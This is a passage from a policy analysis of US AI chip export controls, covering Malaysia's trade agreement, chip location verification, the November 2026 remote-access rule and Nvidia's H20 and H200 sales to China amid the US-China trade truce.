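The Attorney-General's Chambers added that Malaysia can leave the agreement at any time by giving written notice, without American consent, according to The Vibes' *Attorney-General’s Chambers* (2025). It would then end after 180 days.

The ministry is right about the veto and Malaysian law, but it makes the security clauses sound milder than they are. It says Article 5.1 requires discussions before any action, but under the article Malaysia "shall adopt or maintain" an equivalent measure once the United States notifies it, unless the two countries agree on a timetable. The ministry also says Article 5.2 "merely" commits the two countries to cooperate on sensitive technology, which omits the promise to align with all American export controls, the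 clause that matters most for chips.

Malaysia has the right to leave the agreement, but doing so would put the lower tariff at risk. The economic argument for signing was therefore stronger than the argument that Malaysia had given up little. Zafrul himself acknowledged before leaving office that the arrangement was lopsided, according to Griffith University's *Malaysia and the United States*.

Five opposition members of parliament sued Anwar and the government over the agreement. In June 2026 the government asked the court to throw out the case, as The Star's *Anwar, govt apply to strike out MPs' suit over US tariff deal* (2026) reported.

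### Why the agreement is not in force

The agreement takes effect 60 days after both countries confirm in writing that they have completed their legal procedures, unless they agree on another date. Malaysia had not ratified it by late July 2026, and there has been no sign of ratification since. The security clauses therefore do not bind Malaysia.

On 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the reciprocal tariffs. This removed much of Malaysia's reason to ratify the agreement, because it had made its promises in exchange for a lower tariff rate. On 15 March Zafrul's successor, Johari Abdul Ghani, declared the agreement "null and void". The government withdrew the statement on 16 March but confirmed it on 17 March, according to CSIS's *The Latest on Southeast Asia*.

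The Trump administration used other laws to replace the tariff. Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974 allows a tariff for up to 150 days, and Section 301 allows tariffs in response to unfair trade practices.

| Period | US tariff on most Malaysian goods | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Before the ruling | 19% | Emergency powers law |
| From February 2026 | 10% | Section 122 |
| From 24 July 2026 | 10% | Section 301, over forced labour |
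| Proposed for 2027 | Up to 28% in total | Section 301, over forced labour and excess production |

In July the United States set forced-labour tariffs of between 10 and 12.5 per cent on 60 economies (Xinhua, *Malaysia to continue engagement with US over forced labor tariffs, says PM*, 2026). Malaysia got the lowest rate, which Yusof (2026) attributed in *Why Malaysia’s 10% US tariff advantage may be short lived* to forced-labour reforms that Malaysia had promised. The trade agreement contains one such promise, to ban imports of goods made with forced labour, so parts of the agreement still influenced tariffs even though it had no legal force.

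By then Johari no longer treated the agreement as dead. He said Malaysia would have two years after ratification to deal with forced labour and excess industrial capacity (Malaysiakini's *Forced labour* (2026)). He also promised to consult members of parliament before any decision to ratify.

On 25 November the US Trade Representative proposed a further tariff of up to 18 per cent on Malaysian goods because of excess production. The rate could rise to 25 per cent if talks go badly, according to Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026), and the final decision is due in the first quarter of 2027. Johari told parliament on 1 December that the total could reach 28 per cent, and that the agreement had promised a maximum of 19 (Free Malaysia Today's *US tariff on Malaysian goods could reach 28%, says Johari* (2026)).

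Johari's argument has little support in the agreement's text. Under Article 7.4, the agreement does not prevent either country from imposing additional tariffs against unfair trade practices. USTR (2026) based the proposed tariffs on a finding that 14 economies' practices were unreasonable and burdened American commerce, which is the kind of reason the article allows. The 19 per cent rate would therefore not have been a firm limit even if Malaysia had ratified the agreement. Johari may still win a lower rate by reminding American negotiators that Malaysia was among the first countries to sign.

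### Checking where a chip is

Because Malaysia's promises have no legal force and smugglers lie on forms, some American legislators want evidence of location from the chips themselves. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced a version in the House. As introduced, the bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require that advanced AI chips have a way to verify their location before companies export them. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had gone to an unauthorised place or user, or that someone had tampered with it.

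The bill doesn't prescribe a technology, but researchers have proposed one that relies on the speed of light:

1. A trusted server at a known location, for example in Singapore, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key in its hardware and returns it. Another chip cannot produce the same signature.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.
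4. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. A reply within two milliseconds therefore means that the chip is no more than about 200 kilometres away.

A signal from Singapore to a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds to make the round trip. A smuggler can delay the chip's reply but can't speed it up, so the chip can't appear closer than it is. Ordinary network delays make the chip look further away, so the method gives only a rough location, but that is enough to tell southern Malaysia from China. A chip that stopped replying could be broken, switched off or stolen, and an inspector would have to find out which.

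The check would have helped establish whether Megaspeed's chips were still in its data centres. It would not have revealed who was using them, because a chip in Malaysia passes even if a customer in Beijing is using it.

Nvidia opposed building controls of this kind into its chips. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that "backdoors" and "kill switches" would give hackers a way in and destroy trust in American technology. Trust was already a commercial problem for Nvidia because China's internet regulator had summoned the company days earlier over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip. Foreign customers might also worry that a location check could later become a remote off switch.

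Much of Reber's argument is about switching off chips, which Cotton's main requirement would not let anyone do. But Nvidia's concern has some basis, because the bill also directs officials to study further measures, including ways to change how illicitly acquired chips work. Secret keys also have to be well protected, since a thief who extracted one from a chip in China could make a computer in Malaysia respond as if it were that chip.

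In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that can estimate a chip's location from data such as network delays. This makes it difficult to argue that location checks are impractical, but the software does little to catch smugglers, who can choose not to install it. The Chip Security Act does not appear to have become law by early December 2026.

### The Commerce Department rule of November 2026

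On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule that directly addressed remote access. The rule took effect three days later, according to EconoTimes. It also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had never enforced. *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준* (2026), from the South Korean news site iNews24, describes two main requirements.

Exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, which the department considers likely routes for diversion. This is not a ban, and there is no published limit on quantities. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

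A licence requirement applies to data centres anywhere abroad that provide large amounts of computing power to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo, or from Macau. The threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, in one data centre or several connected ones. Computing power that a Chinese company gets through an intermediary also counts.

The threshold is low. It works out as follows:

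12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 758 H100s would take more than a year to perform 10^25 operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, and more than ten years to perform 10^26. If the 300 servers in The Wall Street Journal's example held eight H100s each, their total was about three times the limit. A Chinese company can still rent enough chips to run a finished model for a modest number of users or to train a small one. It might also rent just under the limit from each of several unconnected data centres, though it could not easily combine them for one large training run.

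Recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use commercially are exempt. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, could presumably keep using rented chips to choose videos for its users, but the operator would have to make sure that the same chips weren't also used to train a new AI model.

A Singaporean company with a data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor might experience the rule like this:

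1. It orders 2,000 new Nvidia chips. The supplier needs a licence because the chips are going to Malaysia and the buyer isn't American.
2. BIS asks who the customers are. One is a Chinese AI developer that already rents more than the limit.
3. The company can drop that customer, reduce its share or try to get a licence despite it.
4. If it gets the chips, it has to keep checking, because a customer registered in Dubai may be renting them for someone in Shanghai.

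The rule controls exports and transfers of chips, so it probably gives BIS the most influence over operators that want to expand. Chips already installed may be harder to control. An American competitor nearby would not need the country licence, although it would still have to watch how much it sells to Chinese customers. The rule may therefore move business from local operators to American cloud companies.

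### The timing and first reactions

The department said the rule would stop companies from getting round existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements". The rule came out as Trump left for Asia, three days before he met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, noted that Trump often takes or threatens action on technology before such meetings. It also linked the rule to pressure on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick after reports that his department had ignored chip smuggling.

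It is also unclear which office drafted the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Even if another office wrote it, BIS has to administer it, which means judging the customer lists of data centres around the world.

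Singapore said it was reviewing the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, expected the rule to reduce demand for AI computing in existing and new data centres in Southeast Asia. He thought it would hurt Malaysia most and also affect Thailand and Indonesia.

Malaysia had tried to avoid such restrictions with its permit rule and its promise to align with American controls, but the United States included it anyway. On 12 November, four days before the American rule came out, Malaysia's government said it was considering a law to supervise data centres and their use of advanced chips. Such a law could let officials ask who is renting the chips, a power the permit rule does not give them.

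## Nvidia's sales to China and the trade truce

While the Commerce Department was looking for Chinese users of American chips in Southeast Asia, President Trump was deciding which chips Nvidia could sell directly to China. In 2025 he blocked the H20, allowed it again in return for a share of the revenue, and then approved the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's processing power. China's own import restrictions kept most of the H200s out, and in November 2026 Nvidia announced it had stopped shipping them.

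### The H20 in 2025

On 9 April 2025 US officials told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20, a chip it had designed for China. They cited the risk that H20s would end up in Chinese supercomputers. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) instead describes the requirement as important leverage in the tariff dispute. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter. It then took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and orders it had placed with suppliers, because buyers elsewhere did not want a chip made slower for China.

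On 14 July Nvidia announced that the US government had promised to grant the licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the reversal, saying that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. He also linked the reversal to the trade talks, in which China had agreed to resume exports of rare earth magnets.

On 11 August Trump confirmed that Nvidia would give the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China in exchange for the licences. AMD accepted the same terms for its MI308 chip. Trump said he had asked for 20 per cent and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had negotiated the share down.

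By then Chinese officials were discouraging purchases. They had summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in the H20 and urged companies to avoid the chip, especially for government work. The Financial Times reported that Lutnick's remark about addiction had offended senior Chinese officials. In September China's internet regulator told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the three months to October, so a 15 per cent share would have been worth at most $7.5 million.

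### Comparing the H20 and the H200

The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory. It calculates far faster than the H20 but moves data only slightly faster.

| | H20 | H200 | Limit in the January 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total processing performance (TPP) | 2,368 | 15,824 | Below 21,000 |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes a second) | 4,000 | 4,800 | Below 6,500 |
| Memory capacity (gigabytes) | 96 | 141 | None |

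Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip can read data from the memory beside it. It matters for running a finished model because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the model's weights again for each one. A model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. For a single user:

- the H20 can read the weights 4,000 ÷ 70 ≈ 57 times a second, so it writes at most 57 tokens a second
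- the H200 can read them 4,800 ÷ 70 ≈ 69 times a second.

The H200 is only 20 per cent faster here, and the H20's processor is idle most of the time. Each token needs about 140 billion operations, and the H20 can do about 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, enough for about 2,100 tokens.

A company with many customers can use that spare capacity by serving several at once each time the chip reads the weights. The H20's processor reaches its limit at about 37 simultaneous users and the H200's at about 200. At full load, the H200 can therefore produce nearly seven times as many tokens as the H20. These are upper limits, because a real system also has to store and read each user's conversation.

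Training depends much more on processing power. A run that takes 25,000 H200s about 117 days would take the same number of H20s more than two years.

### The H200 decision and the January 2026 rule

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 per cent. He also approved AMD's MI325X, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the GB300, remained off limits.

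The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026. It had normally refused licences for such chips, but would now consider applications case by case. The limits in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) fit the two chips closely. The MI325X has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 20,900, just under the maximum, while a GB300 has about 60,000.

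An exporter has to meet several conditions before BIS will consider an application on its merits:

- Sales to China must not delay any American order or use factory capacity needed for American customers' chips.
- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and the exporter must list remote users connected with China, Russia, Iran and five other places.
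- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment in the United States to confirm the chips' performance.

The volume cap is high at first but will not grow much, because American buyers have moved on to newer chips. If Nvidia had sold two million H200s to American customers, it could send a million to China. The laboratory test can detect a chip that is faster than the exporter claimed, but it can't show what happens to the chip in China.

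BIS kept its presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centres in other countries. ByteDance could therefore get H200s more easily for a site in Shanghai than for one in Malaysia. The policy made it harder to build large overseas clusters, but it also favoured sites in China, where American inspectors have the least access.

### Whether the government can charge for a licence

The 15 per cent arrangement had a legal weakness. The US Constitution states that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State", and the 2018 law behind the export controls forbids fees for licence applications. In 1998 the Supreme Court applied the constitutional ban to a harbour charge on exports because it was based on the value of the cargo rather than the services the exporter used. Nvidia's payment looks very similar because it is a percentage of revenue.

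Nvidia's agreement to pay is an unconvincing reason to say the money was not a tax, because the company could not sell the chips without the government's permission. Nvidia told investors that officials expected a share but had not published a regulation requiring it.

For the H200, Trump used an import tariff instead. On 14 January 2026 he imposed a 25 per cent Section 232 tariff on chips in the same performance range, with exemptions for uses such as American data centres. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the BIS policy applies only to chips exported from the United States. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* explains that chips bound for China must therefore enter the United States first, which triggers the tariff.

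The Section 232 tariff is easier to defend in court, because Congress has authorised such tariffs and the Supreme Court's ruling against the reciprocal tariffs concerned a different law. But a court could still decide that a tariff aimed at goods in transit to other countries is in practice an export tax. It might also question whether imports that will soon be re-exported threaten national security. Nvidia has the clearest right to sue but had little reason to risk its licences, so the courts may never decide these questions.

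Charging also weakened the administration's security argument. A payment does not make a dangerous chip safer, and the government has less reason to restrict a chip that is safe to sell.

### How many H200s reached China

US approval did not lead to large deliveries. By the time BIS issued its rule, White House adviser David Sacks had already described China as "rejecting" the H200, according to a headline in Roy's *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told Congress on 14 July 2026 that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

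The US government had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Each could buy up to 100,000 H200s, but most of that allowance had to stay outside mainland China, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026).

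AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report from early November, gives the best account of what happened to the rest. Several large internet companies had by then received about 10,000 H200s each, and people familiar with the matter said about 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong. That many chips would provide as much processing power as the EU wants from all seven of its gigafactories after expansion. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so under US law the chips were already in China.

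Nvidia's accounts suggest a much smaller number. It sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In the previous quarter, H200 sales to Chinese customers were less than 1 per cent of data centre revenue of $89 billion, according to *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026). Together these sales come to less than $3.3 billion. If an H200 cost about $30,000, that would buy at most 110,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost $18 billion. Nvidia may not yet have counted the chips in Hong Kong as sold, other sellers may have brought them there, or Reuters' sources may have been wrong.

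Between 30,000 and 110,000 licensed H200s had probably reached mainland China by late 2026, and reported deliveries point to the lower half of that range. Smuggled chips would add to the total. A company with 10,000 H200s could perform 10^25 operations in about 29 days but would need almost ten months to reach 10^26.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Huang had resigned five days earlier over a scandal that included an alleged affair with a suspected Chinese spy. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to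 China Despite US Approval* (2026).

The halt cost Nvidia little, since the licensed sales were only about 2 per cent of its reported $107.6 billion in quarterly data centre revenue. The company had also left Chinese data centre sales out of its forecasts since at least August.

### Rare earths and the Busan truce

China had its own export controls to bargain with. Rare earths are metals used in the strong magnets inside car motors, missiles and factory machines, and China refines about 90 per cent of the world's supply. In April 2025, China responded to Trump's tariffs by requiring licences to export seven rare earths. Some carmakers soon had to halt production because they lacked magnets, which helps explain why the H20 became part of the talks that summer.

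The dispute grew again on 29 September, when BIS extended its Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50 per cent owned by listed organisations. Until then, a listed organisation could often keep buying through a subsidiary that BIS had not named. The change closed this large gap, but it also cut off many Chinese companies at once.

China responded on 9 October. It added five rare earths to its controls and announced that foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the value. This requirement resembled the American rules on foreign-made chips. China would decide case by case on exports for making advanced chips and for AI research with potential military uses. Trump threatened his additional 100 per cent tariff the next day.

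Trump and Xi agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The main terms were:

| United States | China |
|---|---|
| Suspend the rule on subsidiaries for a year | Suspend the October rare earth controls for a year |
| Cut a tariff linked to the drug fentanyl from 20 to 10 per cent | Buy at least 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year from 2026 to 2028 |
| Drop the threatened 100 per cent tariff | Issue general licences for rare earth exports to American users |

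China kept its April controls, so it could still slow deliveries of the first seven metals. Trump said he had not discussed Blackwell chips with Xi, and the published terms did not include the H200. Less than six weeks later, Trump announced the H200 decision and said that Xi had "responded positively". Trump may have hoped to preserve the truce, but China later refused most of the chips, which suggests that it had not wanted them very badly.

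The exchange set an awkward precedent because BIS had presented the rule on subsidiaries as a security measure, yet suspended it about six weeks later. China learned that it could use rare earths to get an American export control suspended. Both countries also used the truce to become less vulnerable, the United States by organising mineral supplies through Pax Silica and China by making more of its own chips.

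### The summits of 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. In May they met in Beijing and created a Board of Trade to negotiate tariff reductions. In September Xi visited Washington, where the two governments extended the truce, which was due to expire on 10 November, to 10 January 2027.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the extra two months would allow time to explore "a bigger deal", according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). He added that China was buying the promised soybeans but falling short on other farm goods. The governments also agreed to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of imports from each other. The examples published in Global Times' *China announces 10 outcomes from latest trade talks with US* (2026) include American medical devices and Chinese toys and home appliances, but not advanced chips.

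*China, US agree on $30 billion tariff reduction and AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the two sides took up AI as a separate subject, planning talks in November on its risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. If, for example, an AI agent running in one country attacked a hospital in the other, the channel could help officials find out whether a government had ordered the attack, but it would not limit what either country builds.

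Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to chips. Ng (2026) wrote in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that they "displayed close rapport" despite the dispute over chips. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). He did not say how either side would check this.

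Bessent also said the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. He blamed the low sales on a "paucity of orders" from the Chinese as they built up their own industry, but this is only partly right. By the end of October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier, which suggests companies wanted many more chips than their government would let in.

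Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. If they don't extend the truce there or soon afterwards, the American rule on subsidiaries and the Chinese rare earth controls could both return in January.

### The case for selling

Supporters of sales want Chinese developers to keep using American hardware and software. Most AI developers write programs with CUDA, Nvidia's software for its chips, and would have to rewrite them to run on Huawei's chips. They have little reason to do this work if they can buy Nvidia chips. If they can't, they will do it and improve Huawei's software in the process, which will make it easier for the next customer to switch.

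Sales to China also give Nvidia revenue to spend on designing better chips, while a ban gives Huawei a large home market without its strongest competitor. Huawei could use the income and experience to reduce its costs, then offer complete systems in the Gulf or Southeast Asia. In April 2026, Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the market would be "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). Kessler made a similar argument for the January rule, saying controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security).

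Finally, supporters argue that China's dependence on American chips gives the United States influence, since it can threaten to stop supplying them. Keeping that influence requires some restraint, because a customer that expects to be cut off will look for another supplier. The April 2025 ban on the H20 probably did more to convince China of that risk than speeches about self-reliance did.

### The case against

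Opponents of selling the H200 to China argue that the country has many skilled researchers, plenty of data and a rapidly growing electricity supply, but cannot make enough advanced chips. The sales would therefore relieve the main shortage holding back its AI developers, who could then train larger models and run more experiments and AI agents. Some of that capacity could help the Chinese military or intelligence services, even if the buyer is a private company.

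If all ten approved companies bought 100,000 H200s each, China would gain a million. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading Ascend 910C chips in 2026. Each 910C has roughly 80 per cent of an H200's processing power, so the American licences could have supplied about twice as much processing power as Huawei's planned output of that chip.

Opponents also doubt that sales would create dependence. They argue that China's leaders want domestic chips whether or not Nvidia is available, and can use the H200 until their own industry catches up. Beijing's import policy supports this view. In July 2026 The Information reported that officials would let companies buy limited numbers of H200s for training but wanted them to prefer Chinese processors for running models. Nvidia would then supply only what Huawei could not, without taking the market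 Huawei already served.

I think this is the strongest evidence in the dispute, and it favours the opponents as far as the H200 is concerned. <br>
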